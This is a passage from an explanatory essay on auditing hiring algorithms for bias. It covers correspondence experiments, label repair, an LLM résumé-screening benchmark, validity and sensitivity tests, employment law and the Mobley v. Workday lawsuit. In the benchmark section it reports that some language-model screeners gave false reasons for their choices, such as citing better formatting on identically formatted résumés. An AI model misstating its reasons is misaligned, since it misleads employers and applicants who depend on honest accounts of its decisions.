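A gap in selection rates may reflect bias, real differences between groups of applicants, or both. To separate the two, researchers can send employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for one trait. In the age experiment that Sariola and colleagues use, economists sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security across 11 US cities. Applicants aged 49 to 51 got 18% fewer calls from employers than those aged 29 to 31, and applicants aged 64 to 66 got 35% fewer.

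The résumés were designed to be equally good, so employers who ignored age would have called the same share of each group. But they called 19% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones. This difference directly measures label bias, which auditors cannot measure from ordinary hiring records.

Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers, then repaired the labels. They estimated how much age had affected each applicant's outcome and changed the decisions where the effect seemed largest, until both groups had the same callback rate. They also tested a common remedy for bias, which resamples the training data to equalize the groups' callback rates. Models trained this way could look fair when judged by the original labels, but had a disparity of about 10 percentage points when judged by the repaired ones. Training on the repaired labels reduced the disparity by up to 60% compared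 with the common remedy.

The researchers also reintroduced selection bias to make the data more like ordinary hiring records. In some cases, a model judged by the original labels then seemed to discriminate against younger applicants when it actually discriminated against older ones. The repaired labels are also uncertain, because nobody can observe how an employer would have treated the same person at a different age.

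An employer can also test its own model with matched applications, as Isley and colleagues did with their admissions models. But the employer learns little from this test about how well the model judges merit, because the two applicants in a pair have the same merit. The model passes if it rejects both, whether they would have been excellent or hopeless at the job.

The repaired labels have the same limitation. They estimate what these employers would have decided if age had made no difference, but employers also make mistakes unrelated to age. If they overvalue rowing club membership in applicants of every age, the repair leaves that error in place. The method also corrects only for traits that somebody has thought to vary.

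### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Auditors can test judgments of merit by constructing cases in which one candidate is better by design. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* does this for large language models, using two axioms. R(c) denotes the set of candidate c's qualifications that are relevant to the job.

- Strict preference: if R(c) contains everything in R(d) and something more, the screener should prefer c to d.
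- Indifference: if R(c) and R(d) are the same, the screener should treat the candidates as equal.

The first axiom covers comparisons like the earlier one in which applicant C was worse than A and B on every count. The researchers took 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and created test cases in four steps:

1. Divide each job description into required and preferred qualifications.
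2. Have a language model write a résumé with exactly the required ones.
3. Make a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing the same number of required ones.
4. For equal pairs, reword a copy of the résumé and give the two versions different signs of race and gender, such as names or awards from professional associations.

The screener then had to choose the better candidate or abstain. The table gives results for seven of the nine models. The first two columns of figures use résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4, which were slightly harder to judge than those by the other model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

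| Screener | Correct choice, one qualification apart | Correct choice, three apart | Abstained on equal pairs, software engineer | Abstained on equal pairs, nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 91% | 90% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 86% | 72% | 46% |
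| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing correctly in 96% of all unequal pairs. Most of its errors, like those of most other models, were abstentions. It chose the weaker candidate in only about 0.3% of pairs. If the employer passes undecided cases to a recruiter, abstentions take up staff time but need not deprive anyone of a job.

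An audit needs both equal pairs and pairs in which one candidate is clearly better, because a screener that always abstained would score 100% on the first kind and zero on the second. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent on equal pairs, but it also often abstained when one candidate was clearly better.

The models did worse overall on equal pairs. When the résumés contained signs of race or gender, most models picked one of two equal candidates more than 10% of the time. Some gave false reasons for the choice, such as better formatting when the two résumés were formatted much the same. When the models could not abstain, they tended to select White men least often, although GPT-5 selected all groups at almost the same rate. Earlier studies had found the opposite bias, and the researchers suspect that training meant to prevent discrimination had overcorrected.

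Real applications are probably harder. When the researchers built pairs from anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer and larger ones generally did better, so current models would probably score higher than those in the table. An auditor can rerun the procedure with new job descriptions, which a model cannot have seen in training.

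A failure on these pairs is strong evidence against a screener, since no reasonable set of priorities favours the candidate with fewer relevant qualifications. A pass is much weaker evidence in its favour, because a program that only counted the qualifications in the advertisement could score 100% without any information about who does the job well. The advertisement may also list qualifications that the work does not require, such as a degree. The axioms also do not apply to a choice between A and B, who each had strengths that the other lacked. The researchers therefore describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

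### Checking whether the model predicts something else

Another approach uses several proxies at once. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for models that may be predicting the wrong thing. The auditor names some permitted outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for Y*, and an impermissible one, such as race. The model should predict the permitted outcomes better. The test with several permitted outcomes has four steps:

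1. Convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome, using a separate curve fitted to data set aside for this purpose.
2. For each person, calculate the loss on every outcome and rank the outcomes from best predicted to worst.
3. Average the rank of the impermissible outcome over everyone. With three permitted outcomes, the average would be 2.5 if the four were interchangeable.
4. Shuffle the losses within each person many times to see how often chance produces an average at least as high. The model passes if this happens rarely.

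Some ability to predict race is acceptable, because past inequality may have made race correlate with Y*. A failure is inconclusive, since the auditor may have too little data.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, recorded as White or non-White, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide information about race, also failed.

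The result on race is less alarming than it looks, because 93% of the students were White. If a score contained no information about race, Step 1 would give every student a 93% probability of being White, and the usual logarithmic loss would be 0.07 for each White student. The test divides grades into higher and lower halves, so a score with no information about grades would give a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore have a lower loss than both measures of grades for every White student, and the model would fail.

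Coston includes the first step so that differences in how common the outcomes are will not distort the comparison, but the step does not prevent this. A better comparison would measure how much the score improves on a guess based only on how common each outcome is.

The first model's rankings are better evidence of a problem with it. Its score ranked a random White student above a random non-White student 89% of the time, a figure that doesn't depend on how many students were White. It ranked students with higher first-year grades above those with lower ones only 63% of the time, although it was trained to predict those grades. The second model's score had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.16 with first-year grades, so its failure probably reflects the test more than the model.

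The same flaw can produce a false pass. Suppose half of an employer's staff are women and 90% of all staff complete their probation. A random score would have an average loss of 0.69 on gender and 0.33 on probation, so with enough staff it would pass.

Even with this corrected, a pass would show only that the score is closer to the permitted outcomes than to the impermissible one. An employer might choose performance ratings and promotions as its permitted outcomes. If the same prejudiced managers decide both, a model could pass by predicting their decisions much better than it predicts gender, and still reproduce their prejudice.

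### How wrong the labels would have to be

An auditor who has only doubtful labels can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an employer runs its model on 200 men and 200 women who already work there. Managers have rated 100 of the men and 100 of the women as good, and the model would have accepted 60 from each of these groups of 100, so by these labels the model meets equal opportunity exactly.

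Now suppose that eight men whom the model would have rejected did not deserve their good ratings. The model then accepts 60 of 92 good men, or 65%, and 60% of good women. Eight wrong labels out of 400, or 2%, can create a gap of five percentage points. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the gap could be as large as 15 points in either direction.

Assumptions about the errors narrow the range. If the auditor is confident that managers' only mistake is underrating women, the largest possible gap in favour of men at 5% is 10 points. An assumption like this needs its own evidence, and a wrong one gives false reassurance. *The Fragility of Fairness* advises auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible, so they can see which ones their conclusion depends on.

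That paper automates the calculation for many fairness measures and for several biases at once. All 14 of the commonly used fairness datasets it examines have at least one of three problems: proxy labels, missing people or outcomes, and organisational policies that affect the outcomes. In one test, with at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, a model trained to have equal error rates could have had the largest difference the measure allows.

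These are worst cases. Supervisors disagree often enough that a few per cent of wrong ratings is plausible, but the errors are unlikely to fall exactly where they do the most damage. The analysis gives a threshold, and the auditor still has to judge whether the real error exceeds it.

Of the measures in the paper, comparisons of selection rates were the most robust to errors in the outcome labels, because they do not use those labels. Comparisons of how often accepted people succeed were the least robust. But a screener that picks applicants at random also passes a comparison of selection rates, because the comparison ignores outcomes. Measures that take more account of merit depend more on labels that may be wrong.

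### What the law requires

US law starts with selection rates. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer whose selection test has an adverse impact must show that the test is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even then, the employer can lose if applicants identify a less discriminatory method that would serve the employer as well.

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures recognise three ways to validate a test. The employer can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test is a fair sample of the work, or that it measures a trait important to the work. The first method requires a measure of performance, so it is subject to the faults of supervisors' ratings and lacks outcomes for rejected applicants. The second and third rely more on expert judgment about the job. The guidelines do not generally require validation when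 a test has no adverse impact, so an employer might never have to justify a test that is no better than chance.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The order did not repeal the anti-discrimination statutes, and applicants can still sue.

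New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias each year and to publish a summary of the audit. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require evidence that the tool selects good employees.

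The city also lets a vendor supply data from many employers, and its worked example appears to merge that data. An audit of pymetrics that merged data this way would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed the 82 positions with adverse impact.

Compliance seems to be poor, though it is hard to measure. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites 2024 research on "null compliance", in which investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers have discretion over whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider who finds no audit report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it did not apply.

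The European Union's AI Act covers more than selection rates. It classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Developers must manage the risks of these systems, examine training data for bias, document the systems and state their accuracy, and employers must assign people to oversee them. The stated accuracy still depends on the label. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

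### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 positions. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

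The rulings so far have dealt with who can sue and for what. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide claim. HR Dive (2026) reports that on 6 March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims.

On 22 June 2026 she allowed most of the plaintiffs' amended complaint to proceed, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday must face claims under California law even when both the applicant and the job were outside the state, because it allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Lawyers discussing the decision on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress that under California law, a company that screens applicants for an employer can be directly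 liable for its own discrimination.

The judge also let stand a claim that the software disadvantages people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday objected to this claim on procedural grounds, so the ruling does not establish that the software uses such gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it.

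Workday says that its technology considers only job qualifications and not protected traits. Even if so, the technology could still have a disparate impact, since a qualification can be more common in one group than another. The pymetrics games contained no obvious information about race either.

The judge will next decide whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed their request to represent classes that it says could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also asked the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, and that employers made the hiring decisions.

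Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes (rejection or silence) from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about the software's effect. Most job applications fail anyway, and a tool could lower older people's chances without changing what a rejection looks like. Comparing recommendation rates by age would be more informative, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include ages. The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

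Judge Lin has described the central question in the age claim as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. The court can answer that without knowing who should have been hired. But if the plaintiffs prove adverse impact in their race or sex claims, the dispute could turn to whether the software's recommendations are related to the job, and the court would then need evidence of validity.
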